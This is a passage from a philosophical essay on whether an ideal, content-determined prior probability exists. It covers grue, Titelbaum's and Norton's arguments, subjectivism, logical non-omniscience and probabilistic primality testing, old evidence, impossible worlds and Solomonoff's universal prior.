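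People agree about the number in this example because the evidence is symmetrical between heads and tails, and such cases can't show which measure is correct. With two kinds of outcome, Carnap's formula gives (500 + λ/2)/(1,000 + λ), which equals 1/2 for every λ. Even the measure that makes it impossible to learn from experience gives the right answer here. To choose between Alice and Bob, we would need agreement about lopsided cases, where they already disagree.

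Even if everybody shared Alice's exchange rate, we would know only how people weigh simplicity, not whether they weigh it correctly. The success of scientists' theories can't show that scientists weigh it correctly either, because that success is evidence about our world, and an ideal prior has to be correct before there is any evidence. Swinburne can answer that he uses only cases in which we think the experts judged rightly, so his argument relies on our own judgement about support. The main dispute is then whether to trust that judgement.

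### Comparisons without numbers

An argument that requires exactly one number for each pair of hypothesis and evidence doesn't refute Swinburne, because he can reject that requirement. He allows that often we can say only that one hypothesis is more probable than another on some evidence, or that a hypothesis is more probable on one body of evidence than on another.

But a similar argument can be made about comparisons. Alice and Bob disagree about which hypothesis is more probable, not just about how probable it is, and simplicity alone doesn't determine who is right. They and anyone else who gave simplicity any weight would agree if the simple hypothesis fitted the data at least as well as the complicated one. So one can read the argument as leaving a partial ranking, in which some hypotheses rank above others however one reasonably weighs simplicity against fit, and many pairs have no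 order.

A partial ranking could still depend on content alone. It rules out the house-number theory of cancer, which is more complicated than the smoking theory and fits the data no better. However, it isn't an ideal prior in the strict sense, because it corresponds to a set of probability functions that agree on the clear cases.

### Support as a basic fact

In a thesis on Swinburne's argument, Ostrowick (2017) considers several ways of setting priors, including using empirical frequencies, applying the principle of indifference, and hoping that enough evidence will wash out the differences between people's priors. None of these yields an ideal prior. Frequencies are themselves evidence, and the principle of indifference needs a preferred way to divide up the possibilities. Enough evidence may make the choice of prior matter less, but it doesn't make any prior correct.

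A defender can reply that the numbers need no further explanation, because facts about support might be basic. They would not follow from anything simpler, and we would know them a priori, by thinking about the propositions. Similarly, orange resembles red more than it resembles blue, and this seems to depend only on what the three colours are like, although we don't derive it from logic or a formula. On this view, the premise that nothing else in the contents fixes the number assumes what it should prove, because the contents themselves fix the degree of support.

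This reply is consistent, and I know of no proof that there are no such facts.

 

It is easier to accept for comparisons than for exact numbers, though, since nobody thinks that orange resembles red to degree 0.83. It also leaves open how anyone could find out the degree of support between two propositions if there is no rule for deriving it from their contents.

### Ramsey's objection to Keynes

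Keynes had claimed that we perceive some probability relations directly. The Cambridge mathematician and philosopher Frank Ramsey replied in *Truth and Probability*, a paper he wrote in 1926, that he didn't perceive them. He suspected that other people didn't either, because they agree so little about which relation holds between any two propositions.

If support were a logical relation, the simplest cases should be the clearest, as they are in deduction. But Ramsey thought that nobody would claim to be sure how strongly "this is red" supports "that is red". Carnap's formula for two kinds of object illustrates the problem, since it gives 2/3 with λ = 2, about 0.55 with λ = 10, and can give anything between 1/2 and 1 depending on λ. People do agree about the general laws of probability, such as the addition rule. Ramsey compared this agreement on laws but not on cases to everyone knowing the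 laws of geometry while no one could tell whether a given object was round or square.

Ramsey had his own account of how people judge support. When asked how probable one proposition makes another, he imagined that the first was all he knew and guessed how confident he would then be of the second. If that is what everyone does, the judgement is about a person's own disposition to believe, and we don't need a relation between propositions to explain it. In 1931, after Ramsey's death, Keynes conceded that our degrees of belief belong to our human make-up and not to formal logic. But he thought Ramsey had not yet explained what makes some degrees of belief rational.

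Swinburne answers the point about disagreement by saying that people share roughly the same criteria for judging evidence but differ greatly in their ability to apply them. The pi student, for instance, can't see an entailment even though it holds.

So failing to perceive a relation doesn't show that it isn't there. But the student knows that running her program for long enough would settle her question, and nobody has a comparable procedure for the two red objects. Ramsey's objection therefore takes away a common reason to believe in a correct measure, without showing that none exists. The objection is weaker against comparisons of support, since most people would agree that a hundred red balls from an urn support "the next ball is red" more strongly than one red ball does.

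### Grue

Nelson Goodman's word "grue", which he popularized in *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955), creates a problem even for comparisons. An object is grue if someone examines it before 2050 and it is green, or if nobody does and it is blue. Every emerald anyone has examined so far was green, and therefore also grue. If past green emeralds support the hypothesis that an emerald first examined in 2051 is green, past grue emeralds seem to support the hypothesis that it is grue, which would make it blue.

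Carnap's formula, for example, gives inconsistent probabilities if we apply it to both "green" and "grue". With λ = 2, after 98 green emeralds, it gives a probability of 0.99 that the 2051 emerald is green. The same 98 emeralds were grue, so it also gives a probability of 0.99 that the 2051 emerald is grue, and hence blue. An emerald can't be green and blue all over, so the two probabilities should add up to at most 1. We can therefore apply the formula to only one of the two predicates, and it gives no basis for choosing between them.

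Grammar gives no reason to prefer "green" to "grue", even though "grue" may seem artificial because its definition contains a date. Suppose that some people grew up with the words "grue" and "bleen", where "bleen" applies to blue things examined before 2050 and to green things not examined before then. They would define "green" as "grue if examined before 2050, and otherwise bleen", and they would find our word artificial for the same reason.

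A defender of logical probability also cannot say that the degree of support depends on the vocabulary, because one of Swinburne's axioms requires that necessarily equivalent propositions give the same support to everything else. "This emerald is green" is necessarily equivalent to its translation into the grue language, so translating the evidence doesn't change what it supports.

The argument defeats the idea that the form of sentences fixes support, but those who think content fixes it have replies. Swinburne's criteria favour hypotheses about properties that are easy to observe. We can tell that a stone is green by looking at it, but to tell whether it is grue we must also know when somebody first examined it. That difference lies in the properties themselves, so it doesn't depend on which word we learned first. Other philosophers say that green things resemble one another in a way that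 grue things don't. Both replies keep support dependent on content, but anyone who gives one must accept that some properties are fit for induction and others are not, even before any evidence comes in.

### Titelbaum's result about special properties

In *Not Enough There There* (2010), the philosopher Michael Titelbaum argued that the problem doesn't depend on odd words like "grue". He considered evidential favouring, where some evidence supports one hypothesis more than another. Favouring doesn't require numbers, so a result about it also applies to views on which support is only comparative.

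Suppose that a piece of evidence and two hypotheses are logically independent, meaning that every combination of true and false among them is possible. Titelbaum showed that the evidence can favour one hypothesis over the other only if the favouring relation treats some properties as special, rather than treating all properties alike.

Suppose the evidence is "the first stone is green", and the hypotheses are "the second stone is green" and "the second stone is round". Most people would say that the evidence favours the first hypothesis over the second, because the word "green" occurs in both the evidence and the first hypothesis. But we can construct another language in which each of the three propositions is a simple sentence with its own unrelated word. The propositions and the entailments between them stay the same, but no repeated word connects the evidence to either hypothesis, and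 we could swap the two hypotheses without disturbing the logic. If the evidence still favours the first hypothesis, it must be because being green is a real way for things to be similar, and having the properties that correspond to the new words is not.

Titelbaum used this result to cast doubt on objective favouring. He assumed, for the sake of argument, that favouring is objective and that people can use it to decide what to believe. To use it, they need some grasp of which properties are special. They couldn't learn all of this from experience, the way physicists learned that mass and charge matter more than colour, because their evidence would have to favour one list of special properties over another, and they couldn't tell which list it favoured without already knowing which properties are special. So at least part of the list must be available to them before they have any evidence.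 Titelbaum found this hard to believe, and the alternative is to give up the assumption that such a relation exists.

If this argument works, it goes much further than the reconstruction of Sobel's, because it rules out even a partial ranking of logically independent hypotheses, unless the ranking depends on a person's own vocabulary or habits. There are two ways to resist it. One is open to Swinburne, who already holds that we know the correct criteria of induction a priori and so can accept the conclusion that Titelbaum finds hard to believe.

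The other way is to deny that people need to know the list. A child who has seen many green leaves expects the next one to be green, not grue, without ever having thought about which properties are special. Her expectations might match the correct measure even though she couldn't say why. This reply allows the measure to exist, since a relation between propositions can hold without anyone knowing about it, but it makes the measure less useful as a standard. A community that expected grue leaves would be just as confident as one that expected green leaves, and neither could find out by reflection which of them was reasoning well.

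### Norton's incompleteness result

Titelbaum's argument concerns evidence and pairs of hypotheses. Norton, in *A Demonstration of the Incompleteness of Calculi of Inductive Inference*, considers whole calculi, or systems of rules for degrees of support. He calls a calculus complete if its relations or theorems capture all the facts about inductive support in some domain, and he argues that no nontrivial calculus is complete. His argument also covers calculi that don't obey the probability axioms, so giving up those axioms doesn't avoid the result.

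Norton's proof makes two assumptions. The first is that deductive relations define the degrees of support, either explicitly or through axioms. This expresses completeness, because a calculus that can't use outside facts about support can use only facts about what entails what. The second is stability, which requires that, beyond some point, describing the possibilities in more detail hardly changes the degrees of support. We can always add detail, for instance by dividing "there will be an eclipse on 1 June" into an eclipse in the morning and one in the afternoon.

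A small case shows how these assumptions conflict. Suppose we know only that exactly one of X, Y and Z is true. Swapping X and Y throughout preserves every entailment, so a calculus based only on entailments must give X and Y the same support. In general, the support for a proposition can depend only on how many of the most detailed possibilities make it true.

Now divide X into two more detailed possibilities, X1 and X2. X then covers two of the four possibilities, and "Y or Z" covers the other two. We can swap X1 with Y and X2 with Z without changing any entailment, so X and "Y or Z" must have equal support. However much detail we have already added, we can add more until X and "Y or Z" again cover the same number of possibilities. So if the degrees of support converge as we add detail, X must end up with the same support as its negation. The same reasoning applies to Y and to Z.

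If the degrees are probabilities, X, Y and Z must each have a probability of 1/2. These add up to 3/2, but exactly one of the three propositions is true, so their probabilities should add up to 1. No probability measure meets both assumptions. A different calculus could avoid the contradiction by giving the same degree of support to every proposition that the evidence neither entails nor refutes. Such a calculus is called trivial because, under it, evidence never favours one open possibility over another.

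One could give up stability and say that degrees of support depend on how finely we describe the possibilities. That means accepting the partition problem, and it leaves no single number for a pair of propositions. Or one could choose a preferred way to divide up the possibilities, or a preferred language. Then the counting argument fails, because we are no longer free to divide X and leave Y and Z whole. But the preference can't be justified from deductive relations, so the calculus relies on an outside judgement about support and is not complete. The values of Solomonoff's universal prior depend on a similar choice, that of a programming language. If the preferred possibilities also have equal weights, then in a large enough collection of propositions most pairs are almost independent, so learning one proposition hardly changes the probability of the other.

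Defenders of content can object to the assumption about deductive relations. Swinburne and Williamson never said that entailments fix all the facts about support. They think support also depends on what propositions mean or how simple they are. Norton's proof shows that a formal system can't generate such facts from logic alone, which rules out the most ambitious version of Carnap's project, whether its results are numbers or comparisons. The proof leaves open whether such facts exist.

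Norton's material theory of induction challenges content-determined support more directly. He holds that the strength of an inductive inference depends on contingent facts about its particular domain. If one sample of bismuth melts at 271 °C, a chemist can infer that all bismuth does, but she can't infer much about other waxes from the melting point of one sample of wax. The two inferences have the same form, but samples of an element such as bismuth usually share a melting point, whereas "wax" covers many different mixtures.

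A defender of an ideal prior would add the facts about elements and waxes to the evidence and ask how strongly the combined evidence supports the conclusion. Norton can reply that we learned those facts by induction, which on his view depended on still other facts. The defender thinks this chain has to end in some degree of support that holds before any evidence. Norton denies that it has to, and his incompleteness proof doesn't show which of them is right.

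### Subjectivism about priors

Subjectivists accept that no prior is the correct one. Swinburne credits the first detailed accounts of their view to Ramsey and to the Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti, who published his in 1930. They require a person's credences to obey the probability axioms, usually arguing that incoherent credences lead to guaranteed losses. Suppose somebody gives each horse in a two-horse race a 2/3 probability of winning. She will think it fair to stake £2 on each horse for a profit of £1 if it wins. Whichever horse wins, she gains £1 on one bet and loses £2 on the other, for an overall loss of £1. She loses because her credences add up to more than 1, which the axioms forbid whatever she thinks of the horses.

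Beyond this, subjectivists allow people to start with any prior probabilities they like. Howson accepts the consequences for induction. He argues that there is no flaw in David Hume's eighteenth-century argument that a theory's successful predictions give no evidence about whether it is true. Many philosophers have tried to find a flaw, because physical theories predict some quantities to many decimal places and it seems incredible that false theories could do so well.

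Subjectivists can still explain why people often agree. In the earlier example, an urn contains 100 balls, of which either 90 or 30 are red, and two reasoners give the 90-red urn priors of 1/2 and 1/100. Suppose they draw ten balls, replacing each before the next draw, and all ten are red. Each red draw is three times as probable if the urn contains 90 red balls, so the ten together multiply the odds of the 90-red urn by 3^10, or 59,049. The first reasoner is now more than 99.99% sure of the 90-red urn, and the second about 99.8% sure. The shared evidence has nearly removed their disagreement, although neither prior was correct.

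The explanation works only for people whose priors are not too extreme. Someone who gave the 90-red urn a prior of one in a billion would still give it a probability of less than one in ten thousand after the same draws. More draws would eventually convince him, but for any number of draws, there is a coherent prior extreme enough to leave the 90-red urn improbable. Subjectivists can call such a person unusual, but they can't say he has misjudged the evidence.

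Swinburne raises a further difficulty about learning. A person would lose money on the two horse bets if her credences conflicted at a single time, but it is less clear why her credences at different times should fit together. Before drawing a ball, she may have a credence of 0.75 in the 90-red urn on the condition that the ball is red. If she then draws a red ball and moves to 0.2, her credences may be coherent at both times. David Lewis devised a betting argument that covers changes over time, but it applies only to people who plan in advance to adopt something other than their earlier conditional credence. With a correct measure of support the problem doesn't arise, because the measure gives the probability of the hypothesis on her total evidence, whatever she believed earlier.

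Subjectivism therefore drops the ideal prior but keeps the requirement of logical omniscience. Savage, who complained about that requirement, was a leading subjectivist. Under subjectivism, the pi student can have almost any credence in rain tomorrow without the evidence supporting a different one, but her credence of 1/10 that the digit is 7 is still a mistake.

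## How there can be evidence for a mathematical statement

Mathematicians use evidence to judge statements they can't yet prove, although subjectivists and believers in an ideal prior both expect a rational person to be certain of every theorem. Goldbach's conjecture says that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, as 100 is the sum of 3 and 97. Nobody has proved it, but computers have checked every even number up to 4 × 10^18 without finding an exception, and number theorists generally take this as some reason to believe it.

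Such evidence can mislead. In 1919 the mathematician George Pólya raised the possibility that, for any limit of 2 or more, at least half of the whole numbers up to it have an odd number of prime factors, counting repeated factors each time they occur. This holds for hundreds of millions of limits before first failing at 906,150,257. Misleading evidence is still evidence, just as drawing three red balls in a row is evidence that an urn is mostly red, even if only 30 of its 100 balls are.

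*A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* notes that Pólya was one of the first to study how mathematicians reason when they have no proof. In his basic pattern, a conjecture A implies B, and A becomes more credible when someone establishes B. Since A implies B, P(B | A) is 1, so Bayes's theorem gives P(A | B) = P(A)/P(B). Someone with a credence of 0.4 in A and 0.8 in B should raise her credence in A to 0.5 when she learns B.

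The twin prime conjecture, that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by 2, is an example. In 2013 Yitang Zhang proved that infinitely many pairs of primes are less than 70 million apart, which the conjecture entails. *A Formal Approach* describes the temptation to become more confident of the conjecture after this proof, and raises the question of how much more. If someone had given the conjecture a probability of 0.9 and Zhang's result 0.95 before the proof, the formula raises the conjecture's probability to about 0.947.

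If a coherent probability function is certain of the axioms of arithmetic, checked cases and related theorems can't raise the probability it gives a conjecture. On the standard Bayesian definition, set out in *Bayesian Problems of Old Evidence*, E confirms T for a person if and only if her probability for T given E is higher than her probability for T. T's probability is already 1 if the axioms prove it and 0 if they refute it, so no evidence can raise it in either case. If the axioms neither prove nor refute Goldbach's conjecture, a coherent function could give it a probability such as 0.7. The checked cases still couldn't raise that probability, because each of them is a theorem and already has probability 1. For the same reason, Zhang's theorem couldn't raise the probability of the twin prime conjecture.

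### A number that is probably prime

Programs that make encryption keys need large primes, and they usually find them with a test that can be wrong. Suppose a program picks a random whole number N near 10^100. The density of primes near a large number x is about 1 divided by the natural logarithm of x, so N has about a 1 in 230 chance of being prime.

The program then runs the Miller-Rabin test. For an odd N, it halves N − 1 until it reaches an odd number d. It picks a random whole number a below N, raises a to the power d, divides by N and keeps the remainder. If the remainder is 1 or N − 1, N passes the round. If not, the program squares the remainder, divides by N and keeps the new remainder, repeating this until the exponent of a has reached (N − 1)/2. N passes if any of these remainders is N − 1, and otherwise fails.

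Every odd prime passes every round. For N = 21 and a = 2, d is 5, and 2^5 = 32 leaves a remainder of 11 when divided by 21. Squaring 11 gives 121, which leaves 16. Neither remainder is 20, so 21 is composite, although the program hasn't found its factors, 3 and 7. An odd composite number passes for at most a quarter of the possible values of a, so its chance of passing ten independent rounds is at most 4^-10, or about one in a million.

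Out of 230 million numbers drawn this way, about 1 million are prime, and all of those pass ten rounds. Of the 229 million composites, at most about 218 pass. So the chance that a number is composite, given that it passed, is at most 218/1,000,218, or about 0.0002.

If the evidence is only that some randomly drawn number passed, even an all-knowing reasoner would accept this figure, because the evidence doesn't identify the number. But the person running the program can see all the digits of N. Once the evidence includes them, the ideal function gives "N is composite" a probability of 0 or 1, and the ten rounds don't change that probability.

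The 0.0002 is even harder to interpret if nobody drew the number at random. Suppose a tester wants to know whether 10^100 + 267 is prime. She can start with a probability of 1/230, because she knows of nothing unusual about this number. Then she notices that it is odd, which doubles the probability to 1/115. It doesn't end in 5, which raises the probability to 1/92. Its digits add up to 16, so it isn't divisible by 3, and the probability becomes 1/61. If the number now passes the ten rounds, her upper limit on the probability that it is composite is about 0.00006 instead of 0.0002. Only the amount of arithmetic she has done has changed, not the number or the axioms. If she tried every possible factor, her probability that the number is prime would end at 0 or 1.

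The one-in-a-million limit is a real chance, because the program picks each value of a at random. If it used a fixed list of values, arithmetic alone would determine whether N passes, and mathematicians have constructed composite numbers that pass for every value on such a list. The starting figure of 1/230 or 1/61 depends on a judgement about which class of numbers to treat N as typical of. The mathematician Doron Zeilberger has imagined "semi-rigorous proofs", which would establish results with high probability instead of certainty. *Plausibility and probability in deductive reasoning* holds that these would be inherently subjective, and the choice of starting figure is one source of that subjectivity.

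### Old evidence and logical learning

The same difficulty arises in physics as the problem of old evidence, in which a fact that scientists already know can't raise the probability of a new theory. The philosopher Clark Glymour raised the problem in 1980. His examples included Einstein's use of Mercury's orbit, Copernicus's use of observations made over many centuries, and Newton's use of laws that Kepler had published long before.

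Garber, in *Old Evidence and Logical Omniscience in Bayesian Confirmation Theory*, divides Glymour's difficulty into two problems. The first is to explain why the anomaly in Mercury's orbit still counts as good evidence for general relativity today, even though it no longer makes anyone more confident. Garber thinks it can count as evidence because discovering the anomaly would have raised our confidence if we hadn't already known about it. The second is to explain why Einstein's own confidence rose in 1915, and a counterfactual can't do this because the rise actually happened.

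In mathematics, the counterfactual doesn't deal with even the first problem. A coherent function can represent the uncertainty of imagined astronomers who never measured Mercury's orbit, but no coherent function that assigns probability 1 to the axioms can represent uncertainty about whether 100 is the sum of two primes.

According to Garber, Einstein became more confident in his theory because he discovered that it accounted for the anomaly. If a scientist builds a theory to fit a known fact, the fit shouldn't make her more confident afterwards, because she took it into account from the start. A logically omniscient scientist is always in that position, since she sees at once which known facts a new theory entails. Garber concludes that Bayesians need an account of logical learning even to explain ordinary science. He also finds it absurd to treat mathematical ignorance so differently from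 empirical ignorance. Not knowing the smallest prime above one million should be no more irrational than not knowing how many volumes the Library of Congress holds.

He compares two ways to model what happens when someone learns that h entails e. In the first, she sets P(e | h) to 1 and adjusts her other credences until they are as coherent as she can make them. This gives her too little guidance. Suppose she had a credence of 0.3 in "h and e" and 0.1 in "h and not e". She now has to move the 0.1. Her credence in h stays at 0.4 if she moves it to "h and e", but falls to 0.3 if she moves it to "e and not h". Other adjustments would raise her credence in h.

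In the second model, which Garber prefers, she conditions on the sentence "h entails e" as she would on any other evidence. To allow this, he treats the sentence as an atom with no inner structure, so a coherent function can give it a probability between 0 and 1. He connects it to the rest of the language by adding the condition that if h is true and h entails e, then e is true.

Suppose a physicist is certain of e and gives h a credence of 0.2. She thinks that "h entails e" has a probability of 0.6 if h is true and 0.2 if it is false. When she learns the entailment, her credence in h rises to 0.12/(0.12 + 0.16), or about 0.43. It rises because the first probability is higher than the second, which Garber's condition doesn't guarantee. The physicist has a reason for the difference, since a true theory of gravity ought to account for Mercury's orbit, while a false one would give the right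 figure only by luck. Someone else could coherently set both probabilities at 0.4, and then learning the entailment wouldn't change their credence in h.

Later work tries to say when the increase is justified. Hartmann and Fitelson (2015), in *A New Garber-Style Solution to the Problem of Old Evidence*, relax some assumptions of earlier solutions. Their agent learns that h adequately explains e, and the explanation need not be a deduction. Roughly, they assume that h is more probable if it explains e than if it doesn't, whether or not its rival also explains e. It follows that learning of the explanation raises the probability of h, but the assumption is already close to that conclusion. Kinney (2019), in *Inductive explanation and Garber-style solutions to the problem of old evidence*, accepts Garber's original solution for the sake of argument, but contends that the versions with inductive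 explanation are either unsound or under-motivated.

In *On the Origins of Old Evidence*, Eva and Hartmann (2019) argue instead that a hypothesis is confirmed when we become more confident that nothing else could account for the known evidence. This would explain why a theory can gain support when a rival's calculation fails, even if nobody has learned anything new about the theory. Howson, in *Putting on the Garber Style?*, rejects the whole approach and argues that ordinary Bayesianism already has a simple solution. But ordinary Bayesianism gives every theorem probability 1, so a solution for Mercury's orbit would not explain why the checked cases support Goldbach's conjecture.

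Garber's atoms can represent the prime test. If "N is prime" and "N passed ten rounds" are atoms, a coherent function can move from 1/230 to above 0.9998, as the tester did. But Garber still requires certainty about everything that follows by the rules for "and", "or", "not" and "if" in the language the agent is using. The logic student who is unsure of Peirce's law therefore still counts as irrational. With 100 atoms, a truth table has 2^100 rows, and a computer checking a billion rows a second would need about 40 trillion years to check them all. The philosopher Ellery Eells objected that agents should not have to be certain of the most complicated of these truths. Skipper and Bjerring, in *Bayesianism for non-ideal agents*, add that people miss logical truths because their resources for reasoning are limited, not because their language is small.

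### Possible as far as the agent knows

Ian Hacking had proposed a more radical change in 1967. He replaced logical possibility with personal possibility. A proposition is personally possible for someone if she doesn't know that it is false. The probability axioms then apply to what she knows to be impossible or necessary. Before the tester does any arithmetic, both "N is prime" and "N is composite" are personally possible for her, so she may give them probabilities of 1/230 and 229/230. If she then finds a factor of N by calculation, "N is prime" stops being personally possible, and she must give it probability 0.

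Hacking did not require a person to know what follows from other things she knows. She may know p and know "if p then q" without knowing q. He thought any such requirement would soon lead back to omniscience. To keep some constraint on rational belief, he changed the betting argument so that the tester is irrational only if a bookmaker who knows no more than she does can guarantee himself a profit.

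Eells replied that this protects anyone who fails to notice her own incoherence. Suppose someone gives "it will rain and it will be cold" a credence of 0.7 and "it will rain" a credence of 0.5, and has never compared the two. A bookmaker who hasn't compared them can't exploit her either. Skipper and Bjerring make the related complaint that Hacking's theory can't represent the logical ability that ordinary people have.

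The logician Haim Gaifman suggested in 2004 that coherence should be local. An agent assigns probabilities to a limited stock of sentences, and the axioms bind her, roughly, only through the logical connections she can establish within that stock. The tester's stock might include "N is prime", the results of the ten rounds and the rule that every prime passes, but not the steps of a calculation that factors N. She can then coherently have a credence of 1/230 that N is prime. If she later adds those steps, coherence requires a credence of 0. This is stricter than Hacking's proposal, because she can't ignore connections inside the stock. But her credences now depend partly on which sentences she is considering, and the theory needs a criterion for when a stock is too small to excuse her for missing a connection.

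*A Formal Approach* points out a gap in all these proposals. They apply the rule that P(A) can't exceed P(B) when A entails B only once someone has proved the entailment, and they don't say what the probabilities should be before then. The tester could start at either 1/230 or 0.9 and still be coherent with what she has worked out.

### Impossible worlds and the collapse into omniscience

Logical uncertainty can also be represented with impossible worlds. Philosophers often describe a credence in a sentence as the total probability of the possible worlds, or complete ways things might be, in which the sentence is true. A logical truth holds in every possible world, so it gets credence 1. In 1975 the logician Jaakko Hintikka proposed including worlds that look possible to a limited reasoner but break the laws of logic. Someone can then be certain of the axioms of arithmetic and unsure of Goldbach's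 conjecture, even if the axioms entail it, because she gives some probability to worlds where the axioms are true and the conjecture isn't.

If every impossible world must obey a weaker logic, such as intuitionistic logic, which doesn't accept "p or not-p" as a general law, the reasoner is omniscient about that logic instead of classical logic. If the worlds need not obey any logic, she can be certain that it is raining and cold yet have no confidence at all that it is raining.

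Skipper and Bjerring explain why we can't compromise by requiring each world to respect the easy inferences while letting it break the hard ones. Suppose that A entails B through a long proof in which each step is easy, and that an impossible world makes A true but not B. Then there must be a first line of the proof that isn't true in that world. All the earlier lines are true there, so the world breaks the easy inference that leads to that line. A world that respects every easy inference therefore respects every entailment that has a proof in easy steps.

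The collapse doesn't depend on talk of worlds. If a person must be certain of the axioms, and of whatever follows in one easy step from things she is certain of, then she must be certain of every line of every proof. This is true however strictly we define "easy", as long as the easy steps are enough to build the proofs.

A person with limited resources could lose a little confidence at each step of a proof. If she starts from certainty and gives each line 0.999 times the probability of the line before, her credence after 1,000 steps is about 0.37, which seems reasonable for a long, unchecked calculation. But her credence then falls at every easy step, which the compromise was supposed to prevent. So she has to be incoherent about at least some simple steps.

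### What an agent could work out in n steps

Skipper and Bjerring accept the collapse argument and place no logical requirements on impossible worlds. They represent a person's logical ability by what she could come to believe rather than what she already believes. She can carry out n steps of reasoning, and a set of rules defines what counts as a step.

Suppose she is certain of p, of "if p then q", and of "if q then r", but gives r a credence of 0.5 because it is true in only half of the worlds she takes seriously, weighted by probability. With n = 1 she can become certain of q but not of r, which requires n = 2. A chain of inferences can lead to statements more than n steps away, so the collapse doesn't follow.

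In the formal model, a line of reasoning expands each impossible world by adding some sentences that follow from it within n steps. The expanded world keeps the original's probability. Skipper and Bjerring prove that if B follows from A within n steps, and a person has credence x in A, some line of reasoning of at most n steps would bring her credence in B to at least x. Similarly, if a logical truth has a proof of at most n steps, she can become certain of it. If the rules can prove every logical truth, these results cover all of logic as n grows without limit.

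Allowing impossible worlds requires a change to the definition of conditional probability. In an impossible world, A and B can both be true without "A and B" being true, so the usual ratio no longer makes sense. Skipper and Bjerring instead divide the total probability of the worlds where A and B are both true by the total probability of the worlds where B is true. Bayes's theorem still holds under this definition.

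The philosophers Francesco Berto and Mark Jago object that the theory describes which inferences someone can make, not which ones she should make. Skipper and Bjerring reply that nobody should make every inference within reach, since she would fill her mind with trivialities, just as collecting every available piece of evidence would leave her with a pile of junk. That seems right, but a theory that doesn't specify what the tester should think about can still constrain her credence once she has done the thinking.

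The model has a more serious problem with ordinary mathematical statements. Reasoning only adds sentences to worlds and never removes a world or changes its probability, so it can't lower the tester's credence in such a statement. Suppose she gives "N is prime" 1/230 and then finds a short proof that N is not prime. Every world she takes seriously now contains "N is not prime", so she is certain of it. But the worlds that contained "N is prime" still contain it, and their total probability is still 1/230.

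A natural repair is to discard any world in which an explicit contradiction turns up and rescale the remaining probabilities to add up to 1. Checked cases can then be evidence. Suppose someone gives 0.5 to worlds where Goldbach's conjecture is true, 0.1 to worlds where it fails for some number below a million, and 0.4 to worlds where it fails only for larger numbers. When she checks every case below a million and finds no failure, contradictions turn up in the second group of worlds, so she discards them. Her credence in the conjecture rises to 0.5/0.9, or about 0.56.

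How much the checking raises her probability for the conjecture depends on the starting probabilities. If she had given the second group only 0.01 and the third 0.49, the same checking would have raised it from 0.5 to about 0.505. Pólya's example is a reason to think that failures can come late. But logic can't settle the choice between 0.1 and 0.01, since both groups of worlds where the conjecture fails may be impossible. A reasoner with limited resources therefore needs a prior over possibilities that an ideal prior would give 0.

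### Full support and uncertain access

Defenders of a correct measure of support can accept these accounts of belief but deny that they count against the measure. They can say that the axioms and the digits of N already support "N is prime" to degree 1 or to degree 0, and that the ten rounds of testing don't add to that support but give the tester evidence about its degree. Her 0.0002 is then her credence that the degree of support is 0. The same account applies to old evidence. The anomaly in Mercury's orbit supported general relativity before anyone had done the calculation, and Einstein discovered in 1915 that it did.

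This defence works as far as the measure's existence goes, because support, as Climenhaga understands it, doesn't depend on what anyone believes. We can be uncertain about a degree of support just as we can be uncertain about a digit of pi.

But the tester can't use the measure to work out how uncertain to be. If the contents of propositions fix the degree of support, then "the axioms and the digits support 'N is prime' to degree 1" is either necessarily true or necessarily false. It is true exactly when N is prime, so her evidence supports it to degree 1 or 0 as well. To find out which, she would have to settle the question she couldn't answer before.

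The defender can reply that credences about access should be judged by some other standard. That is consistent, but it gives up the principle that a person's credence in a proposition should equal the degree to which her evidence supports it, at least for people who can't see all the entailments. Suppose that, after the same ten rounds and with the same information, one tester gives "N is composite" a credence of 0.0002 and another gives it 0.4. The correct value is 0 if N is prime, which makes the first tester closer, and 1 if N is composite, which makes the second closer. But the first tester made better use of the ten rounds in either case.

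## Ideal priors that no program can compute

We could try to write down an ideal prior instead of arguing about whether one exists, and then work out what the two testers should conclude from it. Ray Solomonoff, an American pioneer of artificial intelligence, came close to doing this in 1964. His universal prior gives a probability to every finite sequence of 0s and 1s, and so to any data that a computer can store. But no program can compute these probabilities, and people who later tried to define a prior over mathematical sentences ran into the same problem.

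### The universal prior

The definition of the universal prior starts with a computer that reads a stream of input bits and prints a stream of output bits, which it can't erase. The computer is universal, meaning that for any other machine of this kind, some finite string of bits at the start of the input makes it behave like that machine from then on. A fair coin toss determines each input bit. The universal prior of a sequence x, written M(x), is the probability that the output begins with x. Once x has appeared, the probability that the next bit is a 1 is M(x1)/M(x), where x1 is x followed by a 1.

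Short programs get the most weight, because a particular program of k bits comes up with probability 2^-k. If a 50-bit program prints an endless run of 1s, a string of a million 1s has a universal prior of at least 2^-50. A fair coin produces the same string with probability 2^-1,000,000.

In *Solomonoff Induction*, Sterkenburg (2026) attributes the prior's success in prediction to dominance. Dominance means that for every computable probability measure μ, there is a constant c above 0 such that M(x) is at least c × μ(x) for every sequence x. If k bits of input can make the computer generate sequences with the probabilities μ gives them, c can be 2^-k. So every computable hypothesis starts with a probability above 0, whereas Carnap's formula gives "everything is F" a probability of 0.

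Dominance also limits the number of mistakes. Suppose that a program of k bits prints the sequence we are predicting, and that we always guess the more probable next bit. When we guess wrong, the bit that appeared had a probability of at most 1/2, so M of the sequence so far falls by at least half. But it never falls below 2^-k, so we make at most k mistakes, however long we go on. If a 1,000-bit program prints the binary digits of pi, we get at most 1,000 of them wrong. Leike's *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) states this bound in terms of Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that prints a sequence.

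For random sequences, we can score a predictor by its log loss, which is minus the base-2 logarithm of the probability it gave to the bit that appeared. A probability of 1/2 gives a loss of 1 bit, and a probability of 1/8 gives a loss of 3 bits. Over a whole sequence x, M's losses add up to minus the base-2 logarithm of M(x). Since M(x) is at least 2^-k × μ(x), M's total loss is at most k bits more than that of someone who predicted with μ from the start.

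This bound holds for every sequence, including those that no program could print. That matters because one of the two defences of the universal prior doesn't rely on claims about nature. The other does: Rathmanner and Hutter (2011), in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction*, hold that the computable measures include essentially any conceivable natural environment. Sterkenburg finds such claims hard to evaluate and considers the defence that the universal predictor does nearly as well as any method a program could carry out, whatever the world is like.

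### Approaching the values from below

A program can approximate M(x) by trying more and more input strings for more and more steps. Whenever a string of k bits makes the computer print x, the program adds 2^-k to a running total, unless the string begins with one already counted. The total never falls, and it approaches M(x). But as with the sum h over halting programs, we can't generally tell how close it is.

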